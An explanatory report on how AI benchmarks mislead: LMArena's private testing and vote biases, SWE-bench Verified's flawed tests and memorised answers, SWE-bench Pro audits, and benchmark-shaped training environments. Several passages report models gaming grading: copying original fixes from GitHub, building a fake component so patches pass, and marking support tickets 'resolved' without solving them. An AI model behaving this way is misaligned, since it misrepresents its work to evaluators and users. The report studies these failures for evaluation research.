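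The rules on private testing changed less. LMArena at first marked a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, and removed the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that a company tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three, but Arena has done neither. Companies can still test several versions, receive the scores privately, use the conversations to improve their models and publish only the best score, though readers can see that it is preliminary and new votes gradually reduce the error.

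The operators also filter votes and correct for bias in them. In July 2025 they strengthened a filter that limits how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10 percent of votes. They also discard conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering. In 2026 they began turning some ordinary chats on the site into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the rating formula, much as it does for style.

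*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaderboard has collected more than 10 million votes and has annualised revenue of $100 million from a paid service that gives AI companies and other businesses detailed results. Because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, it has a reason to keep them happy, although it would also lose customers if people stopped trusting the ranking.

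The top models' scores differ little. In late November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, so voters would prefer Carbon over Argon about 51 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked models that carry out longer tasks, using signs of success or failure in real sessions as well as votes. One measure, steerability, originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake straight after a user corrected it, so a model received no credit for getting everything right the first time and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. In September Arena changed the measure to count every reply it could judge. Two weeks later it fixed a similar flaw in its score for recovering from failed computer commands,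 which had ignored sessions in which no command failed.

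## SWE-bench Verified: when passing the tests is not fixing the software

Programmers check software with *tests*, small programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. Benchmarks for AI coding tools use such tests for grading. From 2024 until early 2026, the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. Some good repairs failed its tests, some bad ones passed, and some of its answers had ended up in the models' training data.

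### From GitHub issues to 500 tasks

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a *repository*. Anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an *issue*, and a programmer can propose a change in a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* review the change and decide whether to merge it into the code.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

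In each task, a model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It has to produce a *patch*, meaning a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. The grader then applies the patch and runs two kinds of test:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

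A patch succeeds only if it passes all the tests. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

Programmers wrote each of these tests to check one particular fix that they could already see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to drop the setting, so the test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request. The model isn't given that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

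OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks so that it could remove flawed ones. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3 percent of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3 percent in all. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

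GPT-4o's best score was 16 percent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Most of the 500 remaining tasks were quite easy, with 196 expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 expected to take more than an hour.

### Eighteen months as the standard

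AI companies soon quoted SWE-bench Verified in nearly every major release. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the scores also appeared in sales presentations, and that a survey of 100 chief information officers found outside benchmarks had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI also used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests of whether its models were becoming dangerously good at working on their own. A score that is too low is a serious error in that role because it makes a model look safer than it is.

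By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, and published the results on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It also announced there that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same.

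### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks (%) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a detail of the original fix that a correct solution could do without | 35.5 | 49 |
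| Tests too wide: they check for behaviour that the description does not ask for | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1 | 7 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for these diagrams to show the types written in the code. The programmer who made the change happened to create a function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. If a model's solution has no function with that name, the test file crashes while loading and the solution fails, even if its diagrams are correct.

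In the task sympy-18199, the tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy is a mathematics library, and one of its functions finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request fixed this and two other issues, one involving non-prime p. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three fixes. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed because they had not made the other two fixes.

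The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were the ones a strong model kept failing. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions are much more likely than sound tasks to be in that group. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and those would include most of the tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks have errors.

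All 82 had passed three reviewers in 2024, when one serious objection was enough to remove a task. Many such faults are hard to see by reading a task and show up only when the tests reject a capable model's reasonable solution. Training sets made from GitHub issues have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that in SWE-Gym, one such set, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that reject valid fixes.

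If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, only 2.7 points above the best model's score. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the company looked for another explanation.

### Probing for contamination

The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so their code, fixes and release notes are likely to be in any large collection of training text. OpenAI warned of this when it launched SWE-bench Verified. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues saw little sign of a problem, because most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of that year. But those models could solve very few tasks from either period.

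In 2026, OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question other models. GPT-5 received a task's number, description, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that model could only know from training, and could change its approach after each reply. A third model judged how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

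All three of the models questioned knew some of the answers:

- GPT-5.2 saw part of a sentence from the description of a task in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It named the file and function that the original fix had changed, and wrote out the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the number and topic of a task in Astropy, an astronomy library. It recalled the file, the function and the four lines of code that the fix had removed, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
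- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI published examples of such recall but not the share of tasks on which each model showed it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four other models. People revealed each task's description piece by piece and checked whether the model mentioned anything they had not yet shown it. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65 percent of tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or tests on more than 18 percent.

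Recalling part of a fix doesn't prove that the model needed it. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories without changing how the software worked. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Because the disguise might have made the tasks harder, the researchers also applied it to tasks from after the models' release. Scores on those held steady, though the models took more steps. Familiarity with the old repositories had therefore added several points to the scores. Some of that familiarity helps people who work on Django, for example, but it doesn't help a company whose code the model has never seen.

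Having seen the original fix helps most when the task is badly specified, because even a programmer good enough to work out a well-described repair can't work out an arbitrary name. In the task django-14725, the tests require a new option called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option with that name in about version 4.1, and decided to include it.

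Faulty tests and contamination can together make one model score higher than another that is equally good at programming. Suppose two equally good models each solve 90 percent of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, or about 376. One has memorised nothing from the benchmark and fails all 82 faulty tasks, so it scores 75.2 percent. The other has memorised enough of the names those tests require to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, so it scores 81.4 percent. The gap of 6.2 points is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

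OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI did not measure how much of any model's gain came from memorised answers. But it did show that a company could no longer tell whether a small gain came from better skill or from more exposure to the answers.

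### Patches that pass but fall short

Conversely, a patch can pass every test without being good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; "PR" is short for pull request), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide in practice whether to accept a patch, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. They worked on GitHub much as they normally would, without being told which patches came from people and which from AI.

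The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68 percent of them, even though the projects had merged them all. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue.

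A rising score could therefore hide a mixture of changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but also many more that passed without doing what the issue asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure. A team that picked its next model by test results alone would have overestimated the first improvement and underestimated the second.

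METR also used the results to calculate how long a task, measured by how long it takes a human, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success.

The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested dates from September 2025. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The results show that people should not read a score of 60 percent as "solves 60 percent of real issues", but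 they do not set a limit on what the models can do. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weak, and it largely disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

METR's maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR, unlike OpenAI, did not select tasks that a strong model kept failing. Maintainers also apply a higher standard than the tests, so they may reject a patch that works but is badly written. The sample is too small to show how common unfair rejections are.

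### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark from Scale AI designed to fix the known problems. Its 1,865 tasks are longer, with original fixes that average 107 lines across four files. Each description comes with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests use, which should prevent cases like pylint-4551.

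Deng and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets to limit contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences make it legally risky for companies to train on the code. Another 858 tasks stay private as a check on overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public tasks but only 15.7 percent of the start-ups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of commercial code, though less exposure to that code in training could also explain it.

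OpenAI's probing method found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But the day after the recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the new feature. One task is to let people register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another is to check that a value is not in a list, but its tests came from a buggy version of the project, so a model that follows the instructions correctly will fail.

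Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, compared it with SWE-bench Pro in May. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of correct ones, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had descriptions that left out a requirement, although people had written them specially for the benchmark.

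In July OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Unlike the 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate is for the whole public set, though it would miss any fault that the filter missed. By then the best models had scored 80.3 percent on the public tasks. They could score that high because some broken tasks are too easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess or remember what the others require.

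Models had also found ways to look up the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

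Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired the benchmark in October. They removed 89 of the 731 tasks and made specific repairs to 391 of those they kept.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
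| Grading program or software set-up is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66 percent of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. More than half of the 391 repairs changed only the files that run the tests, for instance to stop the grader from running hundreds of irrelevant tests.

When a test required something that the instructions left out, the team added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to use the new instructions to write a patch that passed the hidden tests. One task is to list the programs installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the old instructions led models to write "Sample.app", and every model failed. After the team added a few words about removing the ".app" ending, all five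 systems it retested solved the task.

The new version also blocks internet access and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the software. Some models that could not download a component they needed had made a fake one, which worked on the machine they were using but failed on the fresh copy.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. Many of the failures on the old version were therefore caused by flaws in the benchmark, although newer models explain part of the rise. Memorisation may also explain some of the rise, because the fixes are older than the models and blocking the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. No one has repeated METR's study on these patches, so the share that maintainers would accept is unknown.

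### The case for a flawed shared test

A task that rejects every model's solution leaves the ranking unchanged. METR says people can still use benchmarks to compare models, and Epoch AI still runs 484 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks under the label "Flawed". The case for using a flawed benchmark to compare models is weaker when contamination affects some models more than others, as with GSM8K, and when only a few points separate the leaders.

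Dan and colleagues add that most models in use are not the best ones. Smaller, cheaper and openly available systems score between 87.2 and 97.5 percent on the team's repaired benchmark, and between 52.9 and 88.2 percent on its 51 hardest tasks, so the benchmark can still help someone choose among them. It can also help developers catch mistakes in a new version of a coding tool, because they have good reason to investigate if the tool fails a task that every recent system solves.

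Outsiders can also inspect a shared test. Auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because the tasks and tests were public. Companies increasingly quote results from private benchmarks instead. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1 percent on an internal test called Expert-SWE but did not say what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but also hides mistakes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is meant to combine some of the benefits of public and private tests. Experts write its 100 tasks and their marking guides, and 76 of the tasks stay private.

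Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an *audit trail*. Along with each score, readers would see:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the organisers did to prevent and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Neither of OpenAI's audits would fully meet it, because the company published its findings without identifying the tasks it judged faulty. Companies already disclose some of this. Ganhotra notes that footnotes in the announcements of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mention signs of memorisation.

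A second score that counts only the 418 tasks without known faults would be especially useful. In the invented example of two models that program equally well, one led by 81.4 to 75.2 percent because it had memorised some names, but both would score 90 percent on those 418 tasks.

The proposal has drawbacks. The repair of SWE-bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours, which is cheap for a large AI company but expensive for a university group. Publishing the unstated details would also give future models the names they are supposed to guess. Organisers could avoid this by adding the details to the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, or by removing the tasks. Such an audit compares tests with instructions, so it would not show whether maintainers would want the code. To show that, the audit trail would need to include a sample of patches that maintainers had reviewed.

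## Training environments modelled on benchmarks

Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in SWE-bench, using the hidden tests to set the reward. Even if a company keeps every benchmark task out of its training data, practice on thousands of similar tasks can make the model better at the benchmark than at other programming. In November 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever suggested that something like this was happening across the industry.

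### Sutskever's hypothesis

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, set out the idea in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He wanted to explain why models did so well on hard evaluations but had much less economic effect than their scores implied. They also made strange mistakes. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the next fix brings back the first.

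His explanation has four steps:

1. Pretraining required little choice of data, because developers used all the text they could get.
2. Reinforcement learning forces developers to choose, because someone has to design the tasks and there are endless possibilities. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing new environments.
3. These teams want the next model to look good at its release, so they take inspiration from the evaluations. He thinks they do this inadvertently.
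4. Models generalise poorly, so this practice raises benchmark scores more than it improves other work.

If models generalised well, the choice of training environments would matter much less, because practice on competition problems would make a model better at programming in general.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. Patel asked what part of a model's training would correspond to what the second student did before the 100 hours. Sutskever replied that such students just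 have "it", so the analogy illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't explain where good generalisation comes from.

Patel summed up the idea by saying that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", who focus too much on evaluations. People often credit this line to Sutskever. The term "reward hacking" is loose here, because the researchers are using benchmarks, the proxy in their development loop, to decide what the training loop will optimise, rather than tricking a grader.

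Sutskever offered no data, and his account of other companies' habits was based partly on what he had heard. He gave another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. His company is looking for better ways to train models, which gives him a reason to stress the weaknesses of the usual ones.

### How companies obtain environments

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies, large and small, for Epoch AI's newsletter. A typical environment is a working copy of a website such as Airbnb. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a grader checks the final answer. A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

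Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Established suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mostly human-labelled data, now sell them too. AI companies also build environments in-house, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Some suppliers make benchmarks as well, but most orders are for reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

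The interviews and other reports that Barber and Denain cite give these rough prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Companies that buy without them may be training on the same tasks as their competitors, including any faulty ones. Mechanize, one of the firms in this market, estimates that the computing needed to train on a task costs about $2,400, so a faulty $200 task can waste about 12 times its price in computing.

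Buyers also specify how hard the tasks should be, because a model usually learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

in 64 attempts, and about 0.92 in 128. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves, and dropping a task once the model passes about 70 percent of the time.

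A minimum pass rate helps to remove impossible tasks, but not tasks whose grader the model can fool. If a model passes three times in a hundred attempts, it may have tricked the grader each time. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Models look up solutions, as some did on SWE-bench Pro, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes. Each repair to the grader deals with tricks that someone has noticed, and the model may find others with further training.

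Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes faults of this kind in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. If a customer-support environment rewards a model for changing a ticket's status to "resolved", the model learns to click the button whether or not it has solved the customer's problem. Other faults teach the wrong thing even when there is no shortcut to exploit. In one example, a simulated sales database sometimes returns information that is minutes out of date. The model makes sensible decisions based on it, loses reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W advises teams to fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5 percent of episodes to fail, though this figure is a rule of thumb from experience, not a measured threshold.

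The need for a grader also affects which work companies train on. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies favour work that is valuable and quantifiable. The founder expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A researcher pointed out that the usual graders in programming miss differences in design quality, as METR's maintainers found with SWE-bench Verified.

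These interviews confirm that teams choose environments in the way Sutskever described, but only partly support his claim that teams copy evaluations. Barber and Denain found coding environments in the style of SWE-bench Verified, and the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. But Barber and Denain quote nobody who ordered an environment to raise a particular score. Benchmarks and training environments would look alike even without copying, because both need tasks that a program can grade.

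### Practice without a leak

*Training on the test task* means using knowledge of an evaluation's type of task during training. Unlike contamination, it does not require the model to have seen any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured its effect on 56 language models that had been pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining.

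Newer models often use more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

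They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the difference between the groups shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving extra training to one group of older models. That group scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without the training, and further training for both groups removed the difference.

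Another experiment makes contamination an unlikely explanation for newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the options were not listed, so newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice and did not necessarily have more knowledge.

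Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. By the same reasoning, Hardt proposes training every model on the same examples before testing it. After this correction, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families, which had seemed very different, performed about equally well for the computing power used.

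The study supports Sutskever's view that developers' choices can raise scores faster than general ability. It also shows that his account of pretraining is too simple, because the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had already used benchmark results to decide what to put in their pretraining data. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Practice may still be useful despite the vanishing lead. Skill at multiple choice has little value outside exams, but practice on word problems may teach a model to work through several steps of arithmetic, which users need. The uncorrected score is more useful for choosing a model to use as it is. The correction helps someone who plans to train the model further or wants to know whether a new design is better, but it requires training every model in the comparison, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading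 commercial models.

### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves. Many benchmarks come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for the final score. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each split, tested both copies on the test split, and calculated what they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

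gap = (score of test-trained copy − score of practice-trained copy) / score of test-trained copy

The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. MATH is a set of competition problems. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate written answers, while reinforcement learning here rewarded only correct final answers.

| Training | MATH score (%) | GSM8K score (%) |
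|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.8 | 88.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the training split | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the test split | 74.0 | 91.9 |
| Supervised, on worked answers from the training split | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| Supervised, on the test split | 64.2 | 79.0 |

With reinforcement learning, the gap was (91.87 − 91.72)/91.87, or 0.16 percent, on GSM8K and about zero on MATH. The gaps were similarly small in further checks with another model family, another training algorithm, and questions on medicine and logic.

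Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer enough to show that a model generalises. The warning is reasonable, but the small gap means that the model learned about as much from practice questions as from the test questions, so it generalised almost perfectly within that type of question. The reward may also have done little to help the model memorise the test, because it depended only on whether the answer was right. The model reached 73.6 percent after training on just a tenth of the MATH training split, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities it already had.

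The gap between the copies trained on the training questions and on the test questions was much larger with supervised training, at 35 percent on MATH. However, this contrast is less informative because supervised training on either split left the model worse than it was before any training, so the score of the copy trained on the test questions was not a good estimate of the best possible score.

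In an experiment that bears more directly on Sutskever's fourth step, researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of other problems, ordered from most to least similar to the training problems. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25, 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points on the first four groups and lost 2.5 points on the last. The 3-billion-parameter model also went from a small gain to a loss. Each group had only 80 problems, so a 2.5-point loss amounts to two problems and could easily be chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that training helped less as the problems became less similar to those in training. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, and larger ones trained on many environments may generalise further.

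Checking training data for contamination would not detect environments modelled on benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check covered shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A training task could pass on all three and still require the same kind of work as a test task.

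### The evidence from 2026

Sutskever was describing the models of late 2025, and later ones have done things that narrow practice cannot easily explain. In October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so no benchmark contained them. The models must therefore have generalised from problems with known answers to problems without them, much further than Sutskever's account would suggest.

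However, developers can easily produce practice problems in mathematics and check the answers automatically. Success there is weak evidence about work that nobody can grade automatically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete work that takes a person up to 27 hours about half the time. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

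They were still much weaker on some of those tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

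Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between work with checkable results and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These rejections show a weakness at only one point in time, so the researchers will need their planned repeat tests to show that the gap is growing.

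Their view is compatible with METR's finding of progress on both kinds of work. Suppose success rates rise from 40 to 90 percent on checkable tasks and from 10 to 25 percent on open-ended ones. Open-ended work has improved by 15 points, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 65. Measuring the real gap would be difficult, because a percentage of passed tests and a panel's opinion of research papers are not on the same scale.

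Such a gap would also appear if companies trained on whatever they could grade and never looked at a benchmark, so it would not prove that they copy benchmarks. A better test would compare a famous benchmark with a new one that is equally hard and equally easy to grade. If models do much worse on the new one, developers have probably prepared them for the famous one. Results on METR's new checkable tasks suggest that by late 2026 the best models had skills well beyond the established benchmarks.

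Even new evaluations can resemble training environments. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but probably unable to fully automate AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's performance in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a task of training a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect had offered bounties for training environments that included NanoGPT speedruns. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Mythos on such a speedrun, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a result like this comes from practice on similar tasks.

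The evidence therefore favours a broader version of Sutskever's hypothesis. Developers' choice of environments affects what models become good at, but which tasks developers can grade probably matters more than which benchmarks they want to win.

### More environments or better generalisation

Patel saw two possible responses. Developers could add environments that reward more than winning competitions, such as ones that reward building the best possible application for some purpose. Or they could look for training methods that let a model learn from one environment and improve elsewhere.

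Adding variety to training environments has worked in small experiments such as CoinRun, although the maze with the cheese needed far more of it. Some variety is easy to add, such as typos and missing fields in simulated business data. Auriel W notes that this data is often too clean, so models never learn to deal with these flaws in real records.

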